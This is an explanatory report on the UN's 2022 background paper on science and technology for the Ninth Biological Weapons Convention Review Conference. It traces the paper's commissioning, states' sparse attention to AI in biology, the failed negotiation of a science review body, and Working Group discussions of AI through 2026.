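# The 2022 UN background paper on science and technology for the Ninth Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention

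## What the paper is and how it was commissioned

*New scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention* (BWC/CONF.IX/7) is a background paper that a small United Nations office in Geneva prepared for the Ninth Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), held in Geneva from 28 November to 16 December 2022. Governments commissioned the paper on 11 April 2022 and instructed the office to compile what countries sent in. Anything in it about artificial intelligence (AI) is therefore best read as a government's statement, not a UN finding. A different paper by the same office, BWC/CONF.IX/PC/5, covers what earlier Review Conferences had agreed about each article of the treaty. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) dates that paper to 10 January 2022.

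### The treaty and its reviews

The BWC bans countries from developing, producing and stockpiling biological and toxin weapons. It opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction worldwide, as CBW Events noted in *The Ninth BWC Review Conference* (2022). The biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos counted 185 states parties (countries bound by the treaty) in 2022 in *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation*, her chapter for the yearbook of the peace research institute SIPRI. Nine countries had neither signed nor ratified it.

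Under Article I, the core of the treaty, states may make or keep a biological agent or toxin only if "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" justify both the kind and the amount, where "prophylactic" means preventing disease, as a vaccine does. The same bacterium can therefore be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in a weapons plant. Article I has no list of forbidden agents. A list would have included some very poisonous toxins that doctors and researchers use legitimately, and it would have missed whatever biologists learned to make after 1972, when genetic engineering had barely begun. In the United Nations' *Final Document of the Seventh Review Conference of the States Parties* (2011), states made explicit that Article I covers agents of natural or artificial origin, including altered ones, and applies to all relevant developments in the life sciences and other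 fields.

So the ban covers new techniques, but they can still make it easier to break or harder to police, and states can only respond to that if they follow the science. Article XII, which UNODA reproduces in *Science and Technology under the Biological Weapons Convention*, required a conference in Geneva five years after the treaty came into force to review how it was working. The review had to take into account "any new scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention", the phrase from which the 2022 paper takes its title. Article XII provided for only one conference, but states have continued to hold them about every five years, with each Review Conference deciding on the next.

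The Implementation Support Unit (ISU) prepared the paper. States created the Unit after the Sixth Review Conference in 2006, and it is part of UNODA's Geneva branch. According to Lentzos, it supports the treaty's meetings, helps countries carry out the treaty, encourages others to join, and handles the exchange of confidence-building measures, in which states report on their own relevant activities. It has no mandate to judge whether any state complies. In April 2022 it had only three staff, according to Richard Guthrie's daily reports, which begin with *The Preparatory Committee so far and a look toward the second session* (2022). The BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP), a civil-society network, has published Guthrie's accounts of BWC meetings since 2006. Several delegations wanted the Unit to have a science officer to support a future system of science reviews, but Brazil and Iran told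 the Preparatory Committee that they did not want this.

### From national papers to a UN overview

Governments wrote the science and technology papers for the first Review Conferences. The United Kingdom described this early history in its contribution to the United Nations' *Background Paper on New Scientific and Technological Developments Relevant to the Convention* (1996). In 1980 the treaty's depositaries, the three governments that hold its official texts (the United Kingdom, the United States and the Soviet Union), presented a joint paper. In 1986 they wrote separately. Information from the United States, for example, makes up a six-page addendum of 8 September to the United Nations' *Background document on new scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention* (1986). By 1991 a number of other countries were also contributing.

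The 1996 paper is the clearest early example of a compilation. The committee preparing that year's conference invited any state to send information on new developments, their applications and their relevance to the treaty. The UN secretariat added a two-paragraph introduction and published the submissions it received. Cuba sent a list, several pages long, of what its institutes had achieved in 25 years, from hepatitis B vaccines to 62 types of culture medium. Finland sent one sentence saying that it had made no relevant developments. Switzerland wrote about the "dark side" of genetic engineering, noted that new methods of copying DNA had opened gene analysis to less experienced scientists, and ended by calling for a verification system. Britain sent a technical survey, organised by field, that was meant to weigh the potential for misuse against the potential for better defences. It also asked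 whether the internet, which then linked about two million computer systems, might have a role in a future agreement. Sweden's text arrived late and was published as a seven-page addendum four days before the conference opened.

In their answers, Cuba and Finland took "developments" to mean their own countries' research, while Switzerland and the United Kingdom took it to mean the state of the science and what a weapons maker might do with it.

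Later papers moved towards synthesis. The 2006 background document left out the individual national submissions, according to *The BTWC Seventh Review Conference*, a detailed account of the 2011 meeting by the British academics Graham Pearson and Nicholas Sims. For 2011 the ISU combined synthesis with national submissions. It wrote the main text, an overview based on states' submissions "and other sources", and annexed a second overview by the IAP, the global network of science academies. The submissions of ten states followed in separate addenda. Pearson and Sims welcomed the return of the national submissions.

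That 2011 paper helps in interpreting the 2022 mandate because the instructions were nearly the same. The United Nations' Final Document of 2011 describes a document "to be compiled from information submitted by States Parties" and from information provided by relevant international organisations. The ISU interpreted "compiled" broadly and wrote an overview with scientists' help. It had also submitted *Background information on scientific and technological developments* (2008) to one of the treaty's annual meetings, and it later prepared *Science and technology developments that have potential benefits for the Convention* (2012) for another. The 2012 paper is eight pages long, and more than half of it is a detailed review.

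The series stopped in 2016. That April, the committee preparing the Eighth Review Conference had a list of ten background papers, and delegates looked for some to cut. Guthrie reported in BWPP's *The Preparatory Committee concludes its first session* (2016) that they dropped the one on science. He explained that few delegations found its format, "based mostly on national contributions", a useful tool. Money was also a factor, since the UN translates background papers into all six official languages, and translation makes up much of their cost. Working papers, which states submit in their own names, also dealt with science and were issued only in the language of submission. Delegates told Guthrie informally that they did not mean to downgrade the subject, though he thought it might look that way to outsiders. Eight background papers remained, according to UN Geneva's *First Preparatory Meeting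 for 2016 Review of Biological Weapons Convention Concludes* (2016).

### The late addition of April 2022

The next round began in the same way. The Preparatory Committee for the Ninth Review Conference held a one-day session on 20 December 2021, thinly attended because of the omicron variant of COVID-19, and asked the ISU for eight background papers. Their subjects were:

- confidence-building measures
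- finances
- the understandings that earlier Review Conferences had reached
- the understandings that the annual meetings of 2017 to 2020 had reached
- progress towards universal membership
- compliance
- Article VII, on helping a country that a breach of the treaty has put in danger
- Article X, on sharing biology for peaceful purposes

Science was missing, even though the Eighth Review Conference had put new scientific and technological developments first among the things the Ninth should consider.

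The committee met again from 4 to 11 April 2022 and spent much of the session on Russia's invasion of Ukraine and Russian allegations about US-funded laboratories there. Delegates also returned to the old idea of a regular system for reviewing science under the treaty, which had broad support in principle. Guthrie's report on Friday 8 April mentions "some discussion" of whether to have an additional background document on science, with a decision due on Monday 11 April, when the committee agreed to it. The mandate, given in paragraph 17(i) of the United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022), was for the ISU to prepare a paper on recent advances in science and technology that bear on the treaty, "to be compiled from information submitted by States Parties".

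Guthrie does not name the delegation that asked for the paper or explain why it took the form it did. Six years earlier, states had dropped the science paper largely because it relied on national contributions, so it seems odd that they brought it back with national contributions as its only prescribed source. The 2011 mandate had also allowed material from international organisations.

The way the committee worked is probably part of the explanation. It took decisions by consensus, so a single objection could have blocked the request, and the safest choice was wording that everyone had already accepted. Three of the eight papers on the December list (compliance, Article VII and Article X) carried the same wording about compiling information from states. A text in which the UN itself described which advances were dangerous would have been harder to agree on while one permanent member of the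 Security Council was accusing another of illegal biological work, and an office of three people had little capacity to write one. No record gives these as the committee's motives, but they fit the circumstances better than a belief that the old format had worked well.

The two kinds of paper have different symbols in UNODA's list of conference documents. Five papers that the Unit could write largely from existing records, such as those on finances and past agreements, carry the Preparatory Committee's symbol and date from January and February 2022. The four that depended on government submissions are BWC/CONF.IX/4 to BWC/CONF.IX/7, and the science paper is the last of these. Governments had some time to contribute because the committee moved the Conference from August to the end of November on the same Monday.

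### What a compilation can and cannot show

States do not negotiate or adopt a background information document. In 2011 the President of the Seventh Review Conference, Paul van den IJssel, told delegates that the background papers had "no official status" as an input to the proceedings. Pearson and Sims thought this unfortunate because they saw the information that states submit on science as central to a Review Conference, which has to take new science into account. They have a point about the importance of such papers, but van den IJssel's remark better describes their authority, since a paper commits only the government that wrote it, and only loosely.

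No one reconciles the entries with one another, either. For example, in the addendum of national submissions to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *New scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention* (2011), China warned that biotechnology was now within reach of small groups and even individuals, and that terrorists could exploit public genetic data. Germany acknowledged that open genetic databases and the software for analysing them posed a risk, but reasoned that altering an organism still takes testing, expertise, money and time, so misuse was more likely to come from states than from anyone else. The addendum includes both views without resolving the disagreement, so it would be wrong to quote either as "the UN's assessment".

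The contributors are also a self-selected group. For the 2011 conference, ten of the then 165 parties sent information on science, compared with 27 on peaceful cooperation and 36 on their own compliance. Russia contributed on science in 2006 but not in 2011. Contributors also choose what to cover. The Czech contribution in the 2011 addendum focuses on Czech achievements, including a new microscope and a candidate vaccine against ticks, and Germany stated that it was deliberately leaving some developments out.

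One merit of the format for historians is that it identifies the source of every claim. An overview like that of 2006 is easier to read, but without the submissions nobody can tell which government raised a concern and which would have deleted it. A compilation is therefore decent evidence of what particular governments thought worth telling the others at the time, but much weaker evidence of what they did not think. A country missing from the paper may have seen no danger in a technology, but it may equally have put its views in a working paper, preferred to keep them private, or had no official free to write the submission.

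## What the paper and the national submissions say about AI in biology

This report was written without access to the text of BWC/CONF.IX/7, so it leaves open which governments contributed to the paper, how much each wrote and whether any mentioned AI. Other records from 2022 give some idea of what officials were writing, reading and discussing that autumn, but they do not show what the paper says.

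### The conference documents

The official document list on UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Ninth Review Conference 2022* (2022) includes BWC/CONF.IX/7 as a single item and does not name its contributors. It includes no separate addenda of national submissions like those from 2011.

The United Kingdom was probably one of the contributors. A catalogue of British documents kept by CBW Events lists four "advance" reports for the Conference, all from September 2022, on Article X, Article VII, compliance, and science and technology. The ISU was compiling information from governments on the same four subjects, so the 12-page science and technology report, dated 23 September, looks like Britain's submission for the science paper. The matching subjects are the main evidence for this, since the catalogue gives only the report's title, date and length. A submission would also be consistent with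 Britain's practice, since it sent a long technical survey in 1996 and submitted papers on scientific advances in 2023 and 2024.

Britain also submitted a working paper, WP.9, on how advances in science and technology had affected the response to COVID-19 and what they meant for helping endangered countries under Article VII. The title suggests that British officials saw new science partly as a help in responding to disease. It is unclear from the title whether the advances included AI.

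None of the 65 working papers on UNODA's list has AI or machine learning in its title. Titles are weak evidence, because a paper on the pandemic could also discuss machine learning at length. But governments devoted whole papers to mobile biomedical units, a national inventory of dangerous pathogens, youth participation and gender equality, and apparently none to AI. Guthrie's summary for CBW Events of what speakers said about science in the opening debate does not mention AI or any other specific technology. The speakers he describes mostly discussed whether to review science regularly.

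### What officials were reading and discussing

The preparatory reading did cover AI, however. The organisers of a regional meeting in Panama in August 2022 circulated a reading list, the United Nations' *Regional Preparatory Meetings for the Ninth Review Conference* (2022). It included *Advances in Science and Technology in the Life Sciences*, a 2020 survey from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The survey has about three pages on big data, machine learning and AI, and about one on nanotechnology. Both topics come before a second part on "fields" such as immunology, neuroscience and agriculture. The survey therefore treats AI more as a technique that many sciences use than as a subject in its own right.

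Two months later, on 11 and 12 October, officials and experts had another chance to discuss the science at a conference in New Delhi. UNODA and the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (MP-IDSA), an Indian research institute, organised the conference and subtitled it "Benefits and Risks for the Biological Weapons Convention". MP-IDSA's concept note for it is *International science and technology conference in preparation for the Ninth Review Conference* (2022). According to UNODA's *Scientific and Technological Developments*, the conference's main aim was to review developments relevant to the treaty and prepare for the Review Conference seven weeks later.

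In the *UK national statement at the Ninth Review Conference*, the UK government's representative also told delegates in Geneva that rapid advances offered great benefits for peaceful research but might also increase the threat from people who meant to misuse biotechnology. Iran's working paper on advances in biology, WP.31, instead emphasized the "urgent need" to make them as widely available as possible to developing countries. Civil-society groups made "unprecedented advances in science and technology" one of the five priorities in their *Joint NGO statement* (2022).

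Almost any technology, including AI, can be described as having benefits and risks. Language this general commits a government to very little, and it cannot easily be read as a warning about AI.

The treaty did not require anyone to be more specific. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, published in September 2022, contrasted the BWC with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for a Scientific Advisory Board. The BWC had no effective review process, so following the life sciences relied "entirely on the initiative of States Parties". A national submission would therefore have mentioned AI only if an official in that country thought to raise it.

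### What AI could do for biologists in 2022

An official who wanted to raise AI in biology would have had plenty to write about. The two kinds of AI tool that matter most here are biological design tools and large language models. Biological design tools are trained on data such as protein structures and genetic sequences, and researchers use them to predict how a molecule will behave or to design a new one. Large language models are trained mainly on text, and people use them to explain science, find sources or plan research.

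Biologists were already using the first kind. AlphaFold, described in 2021, accurately predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and EVE, from the same year, estimates the effects of genetic mutations. ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences, came out in September 2022, the same month as the British report.

Language models also existed, but few people outside the field had used one. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the third day of the Review Conference, so governments wrote their submissions before chatbots were widely used. The timing matters because design tools and chatbots raise somewhat different worries. A design tool mostly helps someone who already knows a good deal of biology, and may extend what they can do, while a chatbot can also explain things to someone who knows very little.

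At least one prominent warning came in March 2022, a month before states commissioned BWC/CONF.IX/7, when Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that software built to find new medicines could also propose highly toxic molecules. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* describes this work as among the earliest to raise the alarm about AI in biotechnology, although it concerned chemical weapons. Its practical importance is debatable, because many toxins are already well known and the software did not address whether the molecules would be stable. The Cambridge article nevertheless concludes that the result rightly drew attention to what the combination of technologies could do. The result was also relevant to the BWC, which covers toxins.

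### How the 2022 picture compares with later assessments

The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), an assessment by an international group of experts, was more specific about AI's benefits and risks. It found growing evidence that general-purpose AI was helping science while "lowering some barriers" to chemical and biological weapons for both novices and experts. Experts might use the same systems to develop more advanced weapons or better defences.

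Officials' description of AI in 2022 as a source of both benefit and danger has therefore held up well, but it did not specify which tools to watch. The 2025 finding is about general-purpose systems, including the language models that became widely known only as the Conference was meeting.

AI also changes so quickly that a background paper written for one Review Conference can be badly out of date long before the next. The *International AI Safety Report* noted substantial advances in language models' performance on tests of biological weapons expertise in the eight months since its interim version of May 2024. Models have again improved a great deal since that report.

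Political attention to AI in biology grew quickly after 2022. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) cites a July 2023 Reuters report on US senators' alarm about AI and biological attack, and a March 2024 New York Times article on dozens of scientists backing an effort to prevent AI bioweapons. The InterAcademy Partnership (2024), the network of science academies that contributed to the 2011 background paper, cites a virtual meeting held in November 2023 on what AI might mean for biosecurity and for cooperation under the BWC.

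One gap is clearest in the work on codes of conduct. At the 2022 Conference, China and Pakistan submitted a paper, co-sponsored by Brazil and North Macedonia, promoting the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a set of principles for scientists' codes of conduct. In recommendations published by UNIDIR (2026), a panellist called the guidelines "excellent" but found them heavily oriented towards scientists at the laboratory bench. The panellist argued that computer scientists and AI engineers with no training in biosecurity were now a major source of risk, and proposed naming professionals in AI and computational biology in a draft paragraph on voluntary codes. This is one expert's view, and voluntary codes will not stop someone who intends harm, but they could reach developers who release a biological tool without considering how others might misuse it.

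The treaty's basic prohibition has needed less updating because, as the University of Cambridge article notes, it is based on purpose. Designing a biological weapon is unlawful whether or not AI is used.

Some experts nevertheless want the treaty to name AI. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence*, published in April 2026, recommends that the BWC explicitly address AI, synthetic biology and digital biomanufacturing, for example through the science and technology board that states were negotiating. It also calls for a verification system that can handle "AI-driven pathogen design", and for separate binding agreements on AI that would cover biological threats. Naming AI would add little to what Article I already forbids. Verification is a more serious matter because the BWC has no system for checking compliance. Design work on a computer may also leave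 an inspector less to find than a production plant would.

Experts still disagree about how much AI adds to the danger, partly because outsiders cannot examine much of the evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, key information about malicious actors, the technical obstacles they face and the results of AI safety assessments is kept confidential to prevent misuse, and rules often prohibit testing because the weapons are so dangerous. Researchers therefore rely heavily on indirect measures, such as how well a model answers expert questions. A high score is good evidence that the model has the knowledge, but weaker evidence that a person using it could produce a working weapon.

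Germany's 2011 argument about genetic databases also applies to AI. AI plainly reduces the need for some kinds of expertise, but it is less clear how much it reduces the need for testing, money and time. Much of the current disagreement is about that second question.

Openness is contentious for similar reasons. In 2011 China and Germany disagreed about public genetic data, and a similar argument now concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a continuing debate about the benefits and risks of releasing them, particularly tools that create biological and chemical structures. It also warns that policies that rely on people to notice a danger and intervene may be too slow for the current pace of development.

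## How states weighed scientific change at the 2022 Conference

Governments spent much more of the Review Conference discussing who should monitor scientific developments than discussing the developments themselves. Richard Guthrie recorded in his daily reports for CBW Events that nobody in the opening debate disputed that biology was changing quickly or that the treaty's members needed to know about it. Almost every speaker who raised the subject wanted some kind of regular review. They disagreed about who would sit on a review body, what its purpose would be and how developing countries would benefit. The Conference worked by consensus, so any of the 137 delegations could block a decision it disliked.

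### The case for a standing review

The BWC has historically relied on ad hoc expert panels and occasional submissions from national delegations for scientific input (International Science Council, 2025). BWC/CONF.IX/7 was another round of such submissions. A standing body could raise a new technique without waiting for a government to do so, and could check its first impression a year later. Guthrie thought a regular review would also help governments with their own policies. In Switzerland's statement to the Conference, the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs similarly urged delegates to ensure that the treaty could keep up with the growing pace of science.

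Switzerland proposed an "advisory process" in WP.10, a three-page paper dated 3 November 2022. It had been arguing for science review for years, and CBW Events' catalogue *Switzerland and the Biological Weapons Convention* lists several of its papers on the subject from 2016 and 2017. Other countries had made proposals earlier. India proposed a structured review in 2011, and Australia, Japan and New Zealand proposed an annual one. Russia and the United States had both submitted papers on the question by April 2016, according to a meeting summary by the InterAcademy Partnership (2016).

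Membership was the hardest part of designing a scientific review body. Canada and Germany's paper, WP.20, has almost the same title as UNIDIR's June 2021 study, *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the BWC*, which describes limited, open-ended and hybrid models. A limited body has a fixed number of experts. It is small enough to write a report, but a country without a seat may not trust that report. An open-ended body admits experts from every state party, which makes it more legitimate but also more likely to turn into another diplomatic meeting. In a hybrid, a small group drafts the report and a larger group, open to all states parties, discusses it.

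North Macedonia gave the most practical detail. Its working paper, WP.65, offered draft terms of reference and rules of procedure for an advisory process. One of its diplomats, Ljupčo Gjorgjinski, was also the facilitator for science, who helped the Conference's President look for common ground on the subject. The practical details later disappeared from the negotiating text, even though they had already been worked out.

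### What Russia, Iran and others wanted

Russia also wanted a body to review science, but preferred its own design, a Scientific Advisory Committee (WP.14). It had proposed a committee of the same name in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2016), which starts from the 2011 agreement that an annual review of science was valuable. In what appears to be another of its 2022 papers, published by the United Nations, Russia proposed that members come from a broad range of regions and have equal rights. This is a reasonable request, because if most of the advisers came from a few rich countries, other governments could easily dismiss the advice as those countries' policy. Russia held a side event on its proposal on 30 November. In an undated statement reposted by Embassy Life, it also claimed the backing of three groups of mostly former Soviet and Asian states.

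Iran told the Conference that any review under the treaty "should have tangible results for developing states", and in WP.31 it called for much wider access to new biology. There is a serious argument for this position, although Iran's later actions could make it look like obstruction. Shearer, Vahey and colleagues, at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, note that no protocol or institution gives the duty to share biology under Article X a fixed meaning, so each state interprets it for itself. An exporting country can refuse to sell laboratory equipment on security grounds, and the treaty has no office that could judge the refusal. A panel of scientists that mostly identified dangerous technologies might give exporters more reasons to refuse.

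The argument is weaker as a reason to oppose any review, because countries also need to know about new science to share it. Some delegations made this point when discussing Article X.

Iran belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, which includes most developing countries and was willing to negotiate about science. In WP.53, Azerbaijan submitted the group's proposals for the Final Document on science and technology, the ISU and the programme of meetings between Review Conferences. In WP.56, the group asked for a Cooperation Committee to put Article X into practice. It had dropped some contentious parts of earlier versions of this proposal, such as scrutiny of refused exports, which Western countries had strongly resisted. According to Guthrie, several states, mostly non-aligned, spoke in favour and no Western state commented. This helps explain why some delegations came to weigh the science body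 against what they were getting on cooperation.

China submitted two papers, which UNODA dates to 29 November, one on reinforcing the treaty's mechanism (WP.33) and one on promoting cooperation on peaceful uses (WP.34). Judging by the titles, China also wanted stronger institutions and wider sharing at the same time.

### Whether to name particular developments

A separate dispute concerned Article I, which contains the ban. On 6 December the Committee of the Whole, in which all delegations go through the treaty article by article, began working from COW/INF.2. This document combined all the proposed changes with the text states had adopted in 2016.

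The wording inherited from earlier conferences was very general, like the sentence in the United Nations' compilation for the 2011 conference that extends the ban to every relevant advance in science. Many delegations in 2022 thought the 2016 text already covered everything, while others supported changes that would highlight particular aspects of scientific developments.

Those who wanted to leave the text unchanged were legally correct that the ban already covered new developments. Naming one would add nothing to the ban and might suggest that those left out mattered less. But a general sentence gives little guidance to the people who have to apply it. A health ministry or a software company would learn more from a text that mentioned its own field. Keeping the general rule and adding a few examples could have met both concerns.

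The President, Leonardo Bencini of Italy, handled amendments in a way that made any such addition unlikely. On 15 December he repeated that he would keep a change nobody opposed and try to merge similar ones, but would go back to wording from an earlier conference if anyone opposed a suggestion. This was a sensible way to finish on time, and perhaps the only one, but it meant that a single objection, for whatever reason, could restore the older and more general text. Guthrie worried more broadly that this effect would leave the Conference less up to date at a time of rapid change. He does not say which developments delegations wanted to highlight, so it is unclear from his account whether AI was among them.

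### How a science body became a promise

The proposed science review body was in the forward-looking part of the draft Final Document, along with future meetings, cooperation under Article X and the ISU's staffing. Negotiators treated these as a package, so each state had to find enough in it that it wanted to accept the rest. The review body had the most vocal support of any item, but at least one speaker strongly criticised it in a closed session on 6 December. The package then shrank over the final week.

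| Date in December 2022 | Science review | Cooperation under Article X | New ISU posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Scientific Advisory Process, on a hybrid model | Implementation Steering Group | Four, including a science officer |
| 14 | Scientific Advisory Board, still a hybrid but with many details removed | Steering Group | Two, one for science and one for cooperation |
| 15 | Scientific Advisory Group, with a smaller Scientific Reporting Committee | Cooperation Advisory Group | Two, one for science and one for cooperation |
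| 16 (adopted) | Commitment to develop a mechanism | Commitment to develop a mechanism | One, with no stated role |

Cutting the details to make agreement easier partly backfired, because on 14 December delegates asked how the parts of the science review would fit together, and the explanation had been in the fuller version. Some complained of an imbalance between science and Article X, while others replied that the two complemented each other. The Philippines suggested that the planned expert group prioritise both. Guthrie thought a few more hours of negotiation could have settled the differences among the package's supporters.

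Towards the end of that day, Iran explicitly rejected most of the substance of the forward-looking part. It had done much the same in 2016, when it argued that a substantial programme of meetings would make governments too comfortable and reduce the pressure for a legally binding agreement. That argument was harder to sustain in 2022, because the draft put verification on the agenda for the first time in decades. When asked about its motive after the debate, the delegation immediately answered "unilateral coercive measures", meaning sanctions.

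Sanctions are at least connected to Iran's complaint about access to technology. But rejecting the package meant giving up much more work on Article X than earlier conferences had agreed, and developing countries stood to lose the most. Two days earlier, Iran had proposed compromise wording to try to get around a Russian objection, so it was not simply blocking everything.

Iran's rejection does not fully explain why the science body was removed. The next evening, negotiators discussed the two advisory groups together, leaving the cooperation section mostly intact but shortening the science section. At 11.10 p.m. the talks moved to a smaller room with far fewer people. Both groups were removed by Friday, and there is no public account of who did it. Guthrie attributes the loss of substance to "a very small proportion of delegations".

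That left paragraph 19 of the United Nations' Final Document, in which the Conference "decides to develop with a view to establishing" a science mechanism that would study relevant advances and advise states parties. The wording is deliberately weaker than in paragraph 8, where the Conference "decides to establish" the Working Group. The Working Group therefore existed as soon as delegates adopted the text. The science mechanism would exist only if the Working Group, which also decides by consensus, recommended how to set it up.

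In paragraph 19, states at least agreed in principle that they wanted a mechanism to assess developments as well as discuss them. They put off decisions about its membership, budget and choice of subjects, on which they had disagreed. According to a United Nations transcript, a speaker at a 2026 meeting recalled that states had come close to setting up the mechanisms in 2022 but were not ready. Another United Nations transcript shows that delegates were still negotiating the text in August 2026.

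States also created one full-time ISU position for 2023 to 2027 without specifying what its holder would do. This allowed the many delegations that wanted a science officer to agree on wording with Brazil and Iran, which had opposed one in April. Cost is unlikely to have been the main obstacle. Daniel Feakes, the head of the ISU, told delegates that two-thirds of states parties paid less than US$1,000 a year towards the treaty. Under the reduced programme states finally adopted, a country paying $7,000 a year would pay about $8,000.

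### Why there was no agreed review

In 2022, states adopted neither a political declaration nor a review of each article, the two parts of the backward-looking text that Review Conferences normally also adopt. They would have used that text to record any shared view of what new science meant for the ban.

On 12 December, Russia blocked the Committee of the Whole from forwarding a draft review prepared by its chair, Tatiana Molcean of Moldova. At earlier conferences, such drafts had gone forward with a disclaimer that nobody had yet agreed to the language. Bencini kept the discussion going by treating the text as his own proposal, but on the final day he had to ask whether delegations accepted it. They asked a few questions but were otherwise silent for many minutes. Then Russia said that it could not agree, and that afternoon Bencini announced that he had dropped the whole review.

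Guthrie does not report a reason from Russia, but the most likely one is the dispute over Ukraine. During 2022 Russia had pursued its allegations about US-funded laboratories there through a consultative meeting under Article V of the treaty, which ended without consensus, and a complaint to the Security Council under Article VI, which the Council rejected. Many delegations wanted the review to report these events factually. Guthrie found it hard to see what statement on Article VI the delegations could have agreed on. Other passages were also still in dispute, but nothing in his account suggests that an argument about science caused the review to fail.

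As a result, the Conference adopted no assessment of the science. The ban did not become narrower, because states withdrew none of the understandings from earlier conferences. They may not have lost much on the science, because under Bencini's rule about opposed amendments, a successful review would probably have repeated the general sentence on Article I with few additions. The larger loss was the political declaration, which Guthrie considered perhaps more important than the article-by-article text. States put new science first on the list of things that the Tenth Review Conference, due by 2027, should take into account, as they had for the Ninth.

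### What the silence about AI can prove

The Final Document does not mention AI. It refers to the science paper, BWC/CONF.IX/7, twice, in the account of what the Preparatory Committee had requested and in the list of documents. The Conference "took note with appreciation" of the Preparatory Committee's report, but the Final Document contains no similar sentence about the science paper and no sign that delegates drew any conclusion from it.

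AI's absence from the Final Document shows only that there was no consensus text on it. It is poor evidence that states did not care about AI, because the document also omits subjects that many governments did care about. Gender was prominent in the opening debate, Panama submitted a working paper on it, and many delegations wanted the final text to mention it, but negotiators removed every reference to keep consensus. A proposed database for countries seeking help after an attack and an endorsement of the Tianjin guidelines for scientists also had broad support and were also dropped. The Arms Control Association's *BWC Review Conference Dispatch* likewise reports that many ambitious proposals with support from several regions were missing.

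Working papers and side events are better evidence of interest in AI, because neither required consensus. Any government could submit a working paper, and the titles show that none devoted one to AI. Governments, UN bodies and private organisations could also hold side events. UNODA's programme lists more than 40 events and exhibitions, on subjects such as DNA synthesis screening, high-containment laboratories and disinformation, and none has AI in its title. Deadlock cannot explain this absence, so governments and campaigners were evidently not eager to raise AI with delegates.

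There was also no taboo on naming a technology, since Switzerland had submitted a technical paper on genome editing to an experts' meeting in 2018. However, Review Conference papers tend to concern institutions more than individual techniques, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The ISU's online reading list for delegates included one title on machine learning, *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity*. The toolkit is meant to help investigators with attribution, which means working out who engineered an organism.

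Guthrie's seventeen reports do not mention AI either, but he was summarising three weeks of talks in a couple of pages a day, and some sessions were closed to him, so a delegate could have raised AI briefly without his recording it. Such a remark might appear in the compiled proposals in COW/INF.2, the official summary records or the national statements. Even a clear mention there would show only that one government was concerned about AI, not the Conference as a whole.

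A government worried about AI in 2022 might still have had good reason not to campaign on it. A sentence about AI in the Final Document would have needed every state's consent, while a permanent science body could take up AI and later developments. Switzerland, Canada, Germany and North Macedonia may have pressed for such a body for this reason, but their support is equally consistent with their having given AI little thought.

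## How states have taken up AI since 2022

States have discussed AI repeatedly since August 2023, when they returned to the subject of science. But as of 7 December 2026, they had not adopted any measure on AI or created the science body they promised in 2022. Most of the negotiation has been about that body, especially who would sit on it and what developing countries would get in return.

### The Working Group

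The Working Group is open to every state party and decides by consensus. The 2022 Conference gave it 15 days of substantive meetings a year from 2023 to 2026. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists its seven topics:

- international cooperation and assistance under Article X
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
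- national implementation
- assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII
- organisational, institutional and financial arrangements

The Group also had to recommend how to set up the promised mechanisms for science advice and Article X cooperation. Its report goes to the Tenth Review Conference, which decides what to do with it. The Group had sixty days, fewer than nine per topic. The Ninth Review Conference had urged it to finish early, preferably before the end of 2025, but it missed that date.

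### How AI entered the discussion

In August 2023 the Group spent three days on scientific developments. When delegates gave examples of advances outside biology that could change its risks and benefits, they mentioned AI most often, according to Guthrie's BWPP report, *Working Group discussions on scientific and technological (S&T) developments* (2023). They said AI tools could find cheaper ways to develop new medicines, but also to make pathogens more infectious or more resistant to treatment. They also thought AI might detect signs of an outbreak earlier than existing systems can.

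This was much more specific than the general talk of benefits and risks in 2022. ChatGPT's release the previous November probably helped draw delegates' attention to AI, although most of their examples were of drug discovery and pattern recognition, which are older uses of AI than chatbots.

Guthrie does not say which countries made these points. The three working papers that delegates referred to most came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Iran, so science was not only a Western concern. Britain's papers that month included one with examples of relevant advances (WG/2/WP.8) and one on how a review process should work. A year later it submitted seven pages of examples "worthy of review" (WG/4/WP.6), according to the CBW Events catalogue. Judging by the titles of the two papers of examples, Britain was suggesting subjects for a review body before one had been set up. AI appears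 in neither title.

Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who has chaired the Group since August 2024, made the clearest statement on AI from outside the Western group. Opening the August 2026 session, he cited recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. Guthrie's daily reports on that session, which begin with CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), quote him as saying that AI and biology together were "creating new security challenges" as well as important opportunities for science and medicine. Meyer warned that these capabilities might outpace states' ability to govern them. He was speaking as Chair, so not necessarily for Brazil, and he raised AI mainly to urge delegates to hurry.

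### The trial in Trieste

A more detailed discussion of AI took place outside the official meetings. On 27 and 28 February 2024, 38 experts from 32 countries met in Trieste, Italy, to simulate a meeting of the proposed science body, with AI as the test question. The organisers describe the exercise in the InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention*. The exercise followed the hybrid model from the 2022 negotiations, and its larger, open group had already met online in November 2023.

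Gunnar Jeremias of the University of Hamburg briefed the experts on the questions AI raises for the treaty, and Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham briefed them on what language models and biological design tools could and could not do. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria described how South Africans use AI to monitor pests and manage disease. Two smaller groups then discussed how AI might help or harm international cooperation and security.

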